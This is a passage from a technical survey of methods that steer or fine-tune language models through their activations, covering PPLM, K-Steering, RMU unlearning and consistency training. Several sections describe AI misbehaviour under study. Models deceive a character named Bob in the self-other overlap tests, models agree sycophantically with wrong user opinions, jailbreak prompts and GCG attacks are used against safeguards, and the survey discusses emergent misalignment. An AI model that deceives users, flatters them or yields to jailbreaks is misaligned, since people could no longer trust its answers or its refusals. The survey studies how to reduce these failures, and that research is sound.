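4. A backward pass gives the gradient g with respect to ΔH, and the program updates ΔH ← ΔH + α·g/‖g‖^γ, separately for each layer. It repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times.
5. A last forward pass gives the final p̃. The program samples the token from a distribution proportional to p̃^0.95 · p^0.05, which pulls the text back towards ordinary language.

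The changed cache carries over to the next token. For topics, PPLM takes three gradient steps per token and changes only the cache entries of the last five tokens. It uses a weight of 0.8 or 0.9 on p̃ in the last step. For example, if the gradient steps raise the total probability of the topic words from 2% to 20% without changing the relative probabilities of words within the list or outside it, a weight of 0.9 reduces that total to about 16%.

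For sentiment, γ is 1, so every step has the same length even when the text is already clearly positive. For topics, the program divides by the largest gradient so far, which makes the change smaller where a topic word would fit badly.

Human raters judged whether the text had the desired attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. The table separates the effect of the gradient from that of ranking, which means generating ten samples and keeping those with the highest scores.

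| Method | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 with ranking | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steps | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient steps with ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, almost all the improvement came from the gradient. The text also contained more topic-related words that were not on the list. In one comparison, PPLM put 47.8% of texts on topic, while raising the probabilities of the listed words directly, without changing the cache, put 35.7% on topic. For sentiment, ranking alone worked as well as the gradient alone and kept the text much more fluent, but combining the two worked best.

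Large steps raised the score without producing sensible text about the topic. With the science list and a step size of 0.03, the model continued "The potato" with a passage about research on the plant. With 0.05, it soon wrote "experiment" over and over. The word is on the list, and the score has no penalty for repetition. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens reduced the problem.

### Cost and independent tests

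PPLM is slow because every update needs a forward and a backward pass through the language model, and the model can't start on the next token until these passes finish. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM with ten updates on GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.06 seconds for the model alone. Their method, which uses a smaller language model to adjust the probabilities of the next token, took 0.095 seconds and controlled sentiment slightly better than PPLM. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) reports that PPLM with 30 updates per token took about 80 minutes to write 50 samples one at a time.

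*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested PPLM on GPT-2 Large with 1,000 harmless prompts that might still lead to toxic text, generating 25 continuations for each. At least one continuation was toxic for 52.0% of prompts without steering and 51.8% with PPLM. The paper's own method, also called DExperts, adjusts the output probabilities with two fine-tuned models, one trained on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. It reduced the rate to 12.8% and took 0.33 seconds per continuation, compared with 25 seconds for PPLM.

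Dathathri and colleagues had reported a much larger effect on toxicity. On attack prompts optimised to produce racist text, PPLM reduced the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6%. But on three ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the rates went from 8–12% to 4–10%, and the rate for one prompt rose. The large effect may therefore be specific to the attack prompts, which could depend on activations that any disturbance would disrupt.

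Liu and colleagues tested sentiment steering on neutral prompts, where half of the continuations were positive without steering. Steering towards positive text with PPLM raised that share only to 52.7%, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose from 29 to 142. A few degenerate continuations caused most of that rise. This test was harder on PPLM because it counted all continuations instead of the best of ten. They also tuned PPLM's settings only for toxicity, since the method was too slow to tune again for sentiment.

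### Predicting the reward of a finished answer

PPLM scores sentiment only one token ahead, so it can favour a cheerful sentence that leads to a bad answer. In 2024 Lingkai Kong and colleagues proposed Re-Control, which scores a hidden state h by the finished answer's likely reward. They trained a value function V, a three-layer network, to predict this reward from h. Before generating each token, Re-Control uses gradient ascent to search for a small change u that increases V(h + u).

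V's input is the vector that the optimiser changes, so the gradient passes only through V's three layers, not through the language model. This avoids most of the computation that PPLM needs during generation, but V requires a lot of training data. Kong and colleagues collected hidden states, answers and rewards for 349,000 prompts, according to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025).

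The effect of u depends on where the program adds it. *Test-time reward-guided alignment* describes adding it to the final vector, just before the unembedding matrix W. This shifts the logits by Wu, so it changes the next-token probabilities but not how the model processes the earlier text. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) describes a more general version that also changes the hidden state carried forward to later tokens.

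A value function can also learn from comparisons. Preference data often consist of two answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Re-Control does not use this pairing. *Pref-CTRL* uses it to train the value function and reports consistent improvements over Re-Control, with similar diversity and coherence.

### Why the best direction can depend on the activation

A fixed vector has to help in every context. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is positive if an answer is formal and negative if it is casual, and the second is positive if the reader is an expert and negative if the reader is a layperson. The concept is that the style suits the reader, and the score is

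s(x, y) = xy, with gradient (y, x).

The table shows a step of 0.5 times the gradient from two activations where the style doesn't fit.

| Answer | Activation | Score | Gradient | After the step | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, for an expert | (−1, 2) | −2 | (2, −1) | (0, 1.5) | 0 |
| Formal, for a layperson | (1, −2) | −2 | (−2, 1) | (0, −1.5) | 0 |

The two gradients point in opposite directions. Adding a small fixed vector (a, b) changes the score by about 2a − b for the casual answer and by b − 2a for the formal one, so it can't improve both. If all four combinations of style and reader are equally common and symmetric around zero, the activations with and without the concept have the same mean, so the difference of means is zero.

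The steps also move the second coordinate towards zero. The casual answer becomes more formal, but the model comes to represent its reader as less of an expert. Both changes raise the score, although a researcher probably wants only the change in style. With a non-linear score, the steps can take a suitable direction for each activation, but they can still raise the score in ways the researcher doesn't want.

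### Following a classifier for several attributes

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, used a non-linear score to steer towards several attributes at once. Their method, K-Steering, trains one classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units on activations labelled with a tone or a style of argument. If T is the set of desired attributes and A the set to avoid, the loss and the update are

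L(h) = mean of the logits in A − mean of the logits in T,

h ← h − α∇L(h).

As a PyTorch hook on one layer, a single step looks like this:

```python
def steer(module, args, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    with torch.enable_grad():                      # generate() turns it off
        x = h.detach().requires_grad_(True)
        logits = clf(x).mean(dim=(0, 1))           # one per attribute
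        loss = logits[avoid].mean() - logits[target].mean()
        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)
    new = h - alpha * grad
    return (new,) + output[1:] if isinstance(output, tuple) else new
```

The loss averages over all n token positions. The classifier scores each position separately, so averaging only divides each position's gradient by n, although Oozeer and colleagues argue that it takes the whole text into account. The same α therefore moves each activation less in a longer prompt. With a key–value cache, the model processes each generated token by itself, so that token gets the full step.

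The tests used 1,184 questions that a model could answer in six tones, such as expert or casual, and 978 debate questions with ten styles of argument. The baselines included a difference-of-means vector for each attribute, with the vectors averaged when there were several attributes. For each method and combination of attributes, a search found the largest strength at which GPT-4o-mini still judged the text coherent. A separate classifier on the model's final layer then measured how much the probability of the desired attributes rose.

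| Attributes | Method | OLMo 2 7B, tones | Llama 3.2 3B, tones | Mistral 7B, tones | OLMo, debate | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference of means | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Difference of means | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Difference of means | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
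| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering scored higher than the difference of means in all but one comparison, Mistral with two tones. It also matched or beat deep causal transcoding in every comparison. Its advantage is clearest with a single attribute. With three, neither method raised the probability by more than 0.09, although K-Steering was designed to combine attributes.

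The final-layer classifier was not used for steering, but it had the same architecture and training procedure as the classifier that was, so the two may share errors. To check the results, GPT-4o-mini graded the generated text for the 15 combinations on which the two methods' classifier scores differed most. The final-layer classifier rated K-Steering higher in all 15, but GPT-4o-mini did so in only ten. In the five comparisons with three attributes, GPT-4o-mini rated the difference of means higher in three.

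The advantage also disappeared when both methods changed every layer of the Llama model, each at its best strength. On six pairs of debate styles, one to encourage and one to avoid, K-Steering averaged 0.75 and the difference of means averaged 0.78. The score combined the strength of the change, the success rate and coherence, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Six pairs are too few to rank the methods, but these results are not evidence that debate styles need a direction that changes with the activation.

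K-Steering can also remove an attribute. If g is the gradient of its logit, the method replaces h with

h − 2(h·g/‖g‖²)g,

which reverses the component of h along g. To first order, this changes the logit by −2h·g, so it raises the logit if h·g is negative. In tests on Llama, the method scored higher than removing a fixed difference-of-means direction for six of the ten debate styles. It tied on one of the six tones and scored lower on the other five.

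### Many small steps

The gradient of a non-linear score changes as the activation moves, so several short steps can do better than one long one. In the example of the casual answer for an expert, a step of 1 times the gradient leads from (−1, 2) to (1, 1), where the score is 1. With two steps of 0.5, the first leads to (0, 1.5), where the gradient is (1.5, 0). The second leads to (0.75, 1.5), where the score is 1.125. The two short steps reach a higher score and end closer to the starting point.

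ODESteer, which Zhao and colleagues presented in 2026, makes this idea explicit. As *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) explains, it treats steering as a differential equation, dh/dt = v(h), in which v(h) gives the direction at each activation. Adding αv once is the simplest numerical approximation, a single Euler step, and ODESteer takes several. Its direction comes from the log-density ratio

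s(h) = log p₊(h) − log p₋(h),

where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of activations with and without the desired behaviour.

If both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance, the gradient of this ratio is Fisher's discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, everywhere, so many small steps add up to one fixed vector. If the covariances differ, the gradient depends on h. For example, suppose a single coordinate has mean 2 and variance 1 for the desired behaviour, and mean 0 and variance 4 for the other. The gradient is 2 − 0.75h, which falls to zero at h = 2.67, so the steps stop by themselves. If the variances are swapped, the gradient is 0.5 + 0.75h. Starting from h = 0, each step makes the next one longer, and the activation moves further and further from the data.

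Oozeer and colleagues tested up to ten steps at one layer of the Llama model. Small steps kept improving the result, medium ones gave their best results after about two, and large ones quickly made the text incoherent. The best scores for the six pairs of styles ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, about the same as for one larger step applied at every layer (0.59 to 0.81). Taking more steps therefore made smaller steps usable but didn't raise the best scores.

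Another safeguard is to limit where the steps can go. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) moves activations along the surface of a sphere, so that steering can't raise a score by making them longer. It reports improvements over earlier methods in nearly all its tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity.

### Using a question and an answer as the score

All these scores need labelled data or rewards for each new goal. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, replaces the classifier with a language model that answers questions about activations. To steer, a researcher writes a question q and the desired answer r, such as "What tone will the assistant use?" and "A formal one". The loss is

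L(h) = −log p_D(r | h, q),

where D is the decoder, and its gradient with respect to h shows how to change the activation to make that answer more likely.

In the decoder training method that Barez and colleagues describe, a "control prompt" gives the target model some attribute, such as a persona or a goal, and the program records the resulting activations. Another language model writes the control prompts, questions and answers, and fine-tuning trains the decoder to answer the questions correctly from the activations. The researcher can then ask about an attribute without training a new classifier, if the decoder generalises to it.

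This more general method takes much more computation per step than K-Steering, because the gradient has to pass through a whole decoder instead of a small classifier. It is also unclear how far the decoders generalise. *Activation Oracles* (2025) points out that researchers had trained earlier decoders for narrow purposes, such as describing a model's beliefs about its user, and hadn't tested them on very different tasks. The paper therefore trains decoders on more varied data.

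*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and checkpoint. The paper reports no results for LatentQA, because a broken decoder would have looked like evidence that the method fails. Even a decoder that reads ordinary activations correctly may give a misleading gradient, since the optimiser can find an activation that makes the decoder give the desired answer without changing what the target model writes.

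### Errors far from the training data

Following the gradient of a learned score can move activations away from the data the score was trained on. Suppose a classifier's logit is 2x plus 0.05 times each of 3,000 other coordinates. These coordinates are always zero in the training data, so they never affect the loss, and their small weights keep their random starting values. The classifier can be perfectly accurate, but x contributes only 4 to the squared length of its gradient, while the other coordinates contribute 3,000 × 0.05² = 7.5. About 65% of the squared length of each step is therefore in directions that were absent from the training data.

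In a real model these coordinates would vary a little, and a penalty on large weights would shrink the ones that training doesn't use. But K-Steering trains its classifier with PyTorch's default settings for the Adam optimiser, which include no such penalty. It also trains the classifier only on activations at the last position of each text, but applies it at every position. High accuracy on held-out examples from the last position doesn't rule out either problem.

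A non-linear classifier is no safer than a linear one when activations are moved far. With ReLU units, its logit becomes linear once no more units switch on or off, and it can then grow without limit. Dathathri and colleagues expected such failures and used a KL penalty to limit changes in the model's predictions. K-Steering has no similar term in its loss and relies instead on searching for a steering strength that keeps the text coherent.

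### Compared with fixed vectors and prompts

The computation needed to follow a gradient depends mainly on what the gradient has to pass through. For each token of Llama 3.2 3B, whose activations have 3,072 coordinates, one K-Steering step takes about 1.7 million multiplications. Oozeer and colleagues note that this is several orders of magnitude more than adding a vector, but it is only about 0.05% of what the language model needs. Computation is therefore a weak objection to K-Steering, though a strong one to PPLM and LatentQA. Collecting labelled activations and searching for a good strength are likely to take more resources than the K-Steering steps.

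K-Steering might also cause fewer side effects than a fixed vector. On 171 general-knowledge questions, its accuracy matched the unsteered model's to three decimal places, while steering with the difference of means lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points on Llama. But such an exact match suggests the steering hardly affected the answers. The prompts contained three worked examples, so dividing the gradient by the number of tokens may have made the steps too small to matter.

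Oozeer and colleagues didn't compare K-Steering with prompting, although they prompted the model to answer in each style to get the activations for their difference-of-means vectors. Prompting is therefore an obvious alternative, and in the benchmarks of fixed steering vectors it usually balanced expressing the concept and avoiding side effects better than the vectors did. Using gradients during generation is more promising where a prompt doesn't work reliably and the right change differs from one activation to another.

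A researcher could check whether the changing direction matters by averaging the gradients over many texts and adding the result as a fixed vector of the same length. If this vector works equally well, the classifier is only another way to estimate a steering vector.

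## Fine-tuning a model to reach a target activation

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour permanently, whereas steering and gradient-based adjustment change it only while a program keeps intervening. The internal objective is the distance between an activation and a target. Training updates the weights to reduce this distance until the model produces an activation close to the target without intervention.

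### The matching loss

Let h_θ(x) be the activation at the readout layer for weights θ and text x, and let h₀(x) be the same activation under the original weights. The common form of the loss is

L(θ) = E‖h_θ(x) − t‖² + λ·E‖h_θ(z) − h₀(z)‖².

The matching term pulls activations on chosen texts x towards a target t, which usually comes from a separate forward pass. The preserving term, weighted by λ, keeps activations on ordinary texts z close to their original values.

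The target has to be a constant. Suppose an activation is 1 on a plain prompt and 3 on the same prompt with misleading text added, and training should bring the 3 down to 1. If the target stays in the autograd graph and each activation has its own weight, the two gradients are equal and opposite, so both activations move to 2. The loss reaches zero, but the model now processes the plain prompt wrongly too. Detaching the target removes the gradient for the plain prompt, so only the 3 moves.

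Even with a detached target, training can collapse both activations to zero if the program recomputes the target from the current weights at every step, because the two prompts share weights in any real model. Suppose the activation is w·x, where w starts at 1 and x is 1 for the plain prompt and 3 for the misleading one. The gradient is then 2(3w − w)·3 = 12w, so training shrinks w to zero, where the two activations match.

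When the target is computed with the original weights, the loss is (3w − 1)², which is smallest at w = 1/3. The activation on the misleading prompt then reaches the intended value of 1, but the activation on the plain prompt falls to 1/3. Adding the preserving term for the plain prompt with λ = 9 gives w = 2/3, a compromise between the two terms. A real model has enough weights to treat the two prompts differently, so it can do better on both terms.

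Many programs train LoRA adapters and leave the model's own weights frozen. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, so the program can compute the target activation without keeping a second copy of the model in memory. In the code below, `n` is the number of final tokens that the two prompts share.

```python
def acts(ids):
    model(ids)
    return store["resid"]                  # overwritten by a hook at layer L

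with torch.no_grad(), model.disable_adapter():
    target = acts(plain)[:, -n:]           # original weights
    before = acts(ordinary)

match = (acts(misleading)[:, -n:] - target).pow(2).sum(-1).mean()
keep  = (acts(ordinary) - before).pow(2).sum(-1).mean()
(match + lam * keep).backward()
```

As with any internal objective, layers after the readout layer L get no gradient, so training can change only the layers up to L. When the readout is the attention output of layer L, that layer's MLP also stays unchanged. Training can therefore change the model's behaviour only by changing what the later layers receive through the residual stream.

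Four methods use this loss with different targets:

| Method | Trained on | Target | Preserving term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (2023) | Ordinary questions and answers | Original activation plus a concept vector | None |
| Representation misdirection for unlearning (2024) | Hazardous technical text | A fixed random vector | Activations on Wikipedia text |
| Self–other overlap (2024) | Prompts about another person | Activation on the same prompt about "you" | None |
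| Activation consistency training (2025) | Prompts with a misleading wrapper | Original activation on the plain prompt | None |

### A concept vector added to the original activation

A steering vector that a program computes separately for each prompt can work better than a fixed one, but it needs extra forward passes every time. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, introduced Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) to train the effect of such vectors into the model. For a question and answer x, the target at each chosen layer is

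t = h₀(x) + α(h₀(x⁺) − h₀(x⁻)) + βr.

x⁺ is the text with the added instruction "Give a truthful answer", and x⁻ is the same text with "Give an untruthful answer". The optional vector r is a fixed concept direction, usually the first principal component of the activation differences between x⁺ and x⁻. A later survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), describes LoRRA as using only this fixed direction, but the algorithm can also use the difference for each individual text.

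The loss is the unsquared distance between the adapted model's activations and t over the answer's tokens. The adapters change only attention weights. LoRRA has no separate preservation term, but the target includes the original activation, so the loss also penalises changes unrelated to the added vectors.

Zou and colleagues found that telling the models to be more truthful did not help on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. If the instruction also hardly changed the activations, so that h₀(x⁺) ≈ h₀(x), then with α = 1 and β = 0 the target is about 2h₀(x) − h₀(x⁻). Training toward this target moves the model's activations away from the untruthful ones, which may be why LoRRA worked where the instruction alone did not.

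On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, LoRRA raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 31.0% to 42.3% and that of the 13B model from 35.9% to 47.5%. Adding the difference vector directly reached 47.9% and 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation. Adding a fixed vector reached only 34.1% and 42.4%.

The training texts were general instructions unrelated to the test, so the models can't have learned the answers from them. Greater scepticism alone might explain better scores on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are often popular myths, but it would not easily explain why accuracy on standard question-answering benchmarks also rose during training. The comparison did not include models fine-tuned on truthful answers, so it doesn't show an advantage over training on outputs.

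The same method changed behaviour in text-based games that score an agent for reward, power-seeking and immoral acts. Training the 7B model away from power-seeking and immorality lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, with almost the same reward. Training in the opposite direction raised the 7B model's immorality score to 110.0, but raised the 13B model's only from 96.6 to 97.6. The scores are averages over 30 games, so small differences could be noise.

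### A random direction for hazardous text

Some training uses an activation target to make a model worse at something. Li and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted models to lose knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), minimises

E‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + λ·E‖h_θ(z) − h₀(z)‖²,

averaged over tokens. The texts x are biology papers and documents about hacking, and the texts z come from Wikipedia. The vector u is a random direction that stays the same throughout training, and c sets the target's length.

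Li and colleagues choose the random direction u by drawing each coordinate between 0 and 1 and then scaling the vector to unit length, so no coordinate is negative. In a large activation space, u therefore lies about 30 degrees from the vector whose coordinates are all equal, and two separate draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. This limited randomness probably matters little, because u doesn't have to represent anything.

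RMU computes the loss at one layer and updates only that layer and the two before it. If training succeeds, every token of a hazardous text has almost the same activation at that layer. Later layers receive information about the text only through these activations, so they have little information that distinguishes one hazardous question from another.

The benchmark tests biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores 25%. The table compares RMU on Zephyr 7B with three earlier methods. LLMU and SCRUB train on the model's outputs, while SSD weakens individual weights. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench tests conversational ability.

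| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | 44% | 58% | 7.3 |
| RMU | 31% | 28% | 57% | 7.1 |
| SCRUB | 44% | 39% | 51% | 1.4 |
| SSD | 50% | 35% | 41% | 5.5 |
| LLMU | 60% | 40% | 45% | 1.0 |

RMU also reduced biosecurity accuracy from 75.3% to 30.7% on Yi 34B and from 74.8% to 34.0% on Mixtral 8x7B, while MMLU accuracy fell by no more than two points. Zephyr scored similarly on the public questions and on 122 especially sensitive questions that Li and colleagues had kept out of the public benchmark, both before and after RMU.

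The method also damaged related harmless knowledge. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that Zephyr with RMU answered 25.9% of MMLU's virology questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. The preserving term used general Wikipedia text, so the loss did not train the model to distinguish harmless virology from hazardous virology. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on the same subjects, but they found that RMU worked better with texts unlike the hazardous ones, because training on similar texts could restore the hazardous knowledge.

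Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied why RMU works. They assume that every hazardous token has the activation c·u + ε, where ε is small Gaussian noise. If g stands for the later layers and W for the unembedding matrix, the first-order expansion of the logits is

W·g(c·u + ε) ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·∇g·ε.

The first part is the same for every question, and the second is random, so the logits no longer contain information about the answer. Dang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes less confident and writes wrong or nonsensical text. But the formula doesn't guarantee low confidence, since the fixed part could strongly favour one token.

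Adaptive RMU corrects a weakness in RMU, which fails to converge when the original activations are longer than the target's fixed length c. This often happens in middle and late layers, probably because the three trained layers can only add to the residual stream and would have to cancel most of what earlier layers added. Adaptive RMU sets the target to β‖h₀(x)‖u, whose length grows with that of the original activation, and it works at most layers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) tests another variant, whose target is the original activation plus a random vector, so training doesn't have to erase everything about the text.

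More recent work uses RMU as a baseline to improve on. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations regardless of which features they contain. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method gives lower accuracy on hazardous questions than RMU does, and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU, on Zephyr 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5.

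### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model can fail hazardous questions because its weights no longer store the answers or because it can no longer retrieve them. Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by training linear probes on each layer's activations to pick the right answer. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the model was not computing the answer internally without outputting it. But probes detect only what the model computes for a given question, so they can miss answers that its weights still store. If one layer overwrites the representation of the question, later layers can't retrieve the answer even if they still store it.

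Li and colleagues also ran GCG, a prompt search method, against one question from each subject. It extracted the answers from the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but the model with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. GCG uses gradients to rank replacement tokens, and those gradients are close to zero if the activation stays near c·u whatever the prompt contains. Dang and colleagues likewise argue that RMU resists attacks because attackers have difficulty finding useful changes. The failed search is therefore evidence that RMU blocks this kind of attack, but not that RMU removed the knowledge.

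Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues restored most of the lost accuracy in RMU models without teaching them the missing facts, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. How much this matters depends on who can access the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that serve a model over the internet, which can apply it last and keep the weights private. They state that their approach doesn't address relearning in models with public weights.

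### Making "you" and "Bob" look alike

Self–other overlap uses the model's own activations on a related prompt as the target, unlike RMU, whose target is arbitrary. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) took the idea from neuroscience, where studies link empathy to similar brain activity for oneself and for others. They reasoned that a model would deceive people less if it processed them more like it processes itself.

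The training data are pairs of unfinished prompts about stealing an object and suggesting a room. One prompt in each pair is about "you" and "yourself", and the other is about a burglar named Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference

L(θ) = mean (a_θ(x_self) − a_θ(x_other))²,

where a_θ is the attention output at one layer, such as layer 19 of Mistral 7B. LoRA adapters on the query and value weights supply the free variables.

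As written, the loss detaches neither side. It is equally low whether the model treats Bob as it treats itself or treats itself as it treats Bob, so the formula doesn't favour honesty. Using the original activation on the "you" prompt as a detached target would train the model to treat Bob as it originally treated itself. The loss also has no preserving term, although Carauleanu and colleagues used one on the outputs of small game-playing agents in a separate experiment.

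The main test gives the model a scenario in which it wants to steal an expensive object and only it knows which room the object is in. Another character, Bob, also wants the object and asks where it is. An answer counts as deceptive if it sends Bob to the room with a cheap object. The table shows the results on 250 versions of the question, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Deceptive before | With a request to be honest | After training | MT-Bench |
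|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26 → 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 → 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 → 8.50 |

The effect carried over to most reworded versions of the question. In a treasure hunt with different wording, deception fell from about 100% to zero on the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% on Mistral. In an escape room scenario, it fell to 59% on Mistral and to below 7% on the others.

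The models may have learned to name the room with the valuable object or the key, whoever is asking, rather than to be honest. In all of these tests, that room is both the honest answer and the one a person would choose for themselves. A version in which Bob asks for the cheap object would distinguish between these possibilities. Mistral's explanations also suggest that training changed more than its honesty. The trained model correctly directed Bob to an espresso machine in the dining room, but added that the plastic fork in the bedroom was "a decoy to mislead others".

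Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When asked where Bob thought an object was, after he had seen one in a different room, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys 95% of the time. This rules out a complete merging of "you" and Bob. It is weaker evidence about the habit of naming the valuable room, because both rooms contained the same object.

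Across the MLP layers, the squared difference between activations on "you" and "Bob" prompts fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys, but stayed at 0.527 in Gemma. In Gemma's attention layers, it fell from 11 to 7.67. Deception fell along with this difference, but the training could have reduced deception through some other change to the activations.

A more direct test would be to take the original model, replace only the component of its activation along the difference between "you" and "Bob" with the trained model's value, and count the deceptive answers. The experiment also compared training on activations only with asking the model to be honest, so the results don't show whether it works better than training on outputs. A model trained on a few honest answers would be a useful control for this.

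### The same prompt with and without a misleading wrapper

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative comparison with output training. It addresses two failures in which irrelevant text changes a model's answer. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's wrong opinion, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to carry out a request it would otherwise refuse. If the model responds well to the prompt without that text, its behaviour there can serve as the target.

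Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises

L(θ) = average over layers and tokens of ‖h_θ(x_wrapped) − h₀(x_plain)‖².

The target activations are computed with the original weights, and no gradient flows through them. Early attempts to match activations at every token made the model behave erratically, so ACT matches them only over the longest ending that the two prompts share. The loss covers every layer, but training changes only the attention weights.

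The output-based method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), uses the same pairs of prompts. It records the model's answer to the plain prompt, then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could reduce sycophancy. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion 49% of the time. Replacing its prompt activations at every layer and token with those from the same prompt without the suggestion raised this to 86%, so perfectly matched activations would remove most of the sycophancy. Replacing them only at layer 20 raised it to 65%.

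The table shows how often each trained model resisted wrong suggestions and how often jailbreaks succeeded on one of the two test sets.

| Model | Resists: before | ACT | BCT | Jailbreaks: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 64% | 62% | 54% | 17% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 82% | 80% | 71% | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 73% | 74% | 89% | 72% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% | 76% | 56% | 11% |
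| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 87% | 89% | 68% | 52% | 3% |

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT stopped far more jailbreaks. BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous, with the model answering 76% of these after BCT and 88% after ACT. This difference in refusals does not fully explain ACT's weaker defence against jailbreaks. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut jailbreak success to 11% while the share of harmless requests answered stayed at 93% on one test and fell from 97% to 89% on the other.

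In Gemma 2 2B, ACT achieved only about 40% of the gain from replacing activations directly. Training may not have matched the activations closely enough. Training also left out the wrapper's tokens, which the model can still attend to while writing its answer. When Irpan and colleagues trained only the second half of the layers, resistance fell from 64% to 60%, but general-knowledge accuracy was slightly higher.

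An experiment on Gemma 3 4B tracked both losses during training against sycophancy to see whether ACT and BCT taught the model the same thing. ACT brought the activations on the prompts with and without the wrapper closer together but barely lowered BCT's loss. BCT lowered its own loss while those activations moved further apart. The two trained models resisted wrong suggestions about equally often. Matching activations can therefore produce this behaviour but is not necessary for it, and the distance between activations is a poor measure of whether a model has learned to ignore the wrapper.

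ACT neither failed nor worked much better than BCT, although Irpan and colleagues had expected one or the other. Training Gemini with both losses gave almost the same result as BCT alone, possibly because BCT's gradients were much larger. BCT is easier to add to an existing training process because it needs no access to activations. Both methods copy the model's behaviour on plain prompts, including any mistakes, so the researchers used only jailbreak examples where the model refused the plain request.

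## Penalising a concept direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning examples can teach a model more than the intended task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. If a direction v represents an unwanted trait, a researcher can try to control the trait during training through the activation's component along v. These methods let the task loss shape the rest of the activation, unlike a matching loss, which sets a target for all of it.

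| Mechanism | What the program does | Gradient along v |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Adds λ(v·h)² to the task loss | Gains an extra term, 2λ(v·h)v |
| Removal | Replaces h with h − (v·h)v | Stops at this layer |
| Preventative steering | Replaces h with h + εv | Passes through, but later layers receive a different activation |
| Reward | Scores finished text with a probe or projection | None passes through the score |

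The code for the first three differs by only a line:

```python
def edit(module, args, output):                    # forward hook at layer L
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    new = h - (h @ v).unsqueeze(-1) * v            # removal
    # new = h + eps * v                            # preventative steering
    return (new,) + output[1:] if isinstance(output, tuple) else new

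# penalty: no edit, only a second term in the loss
loss = task_loss + lam * (acts["resid"] @ v).pow(2).mean()
```

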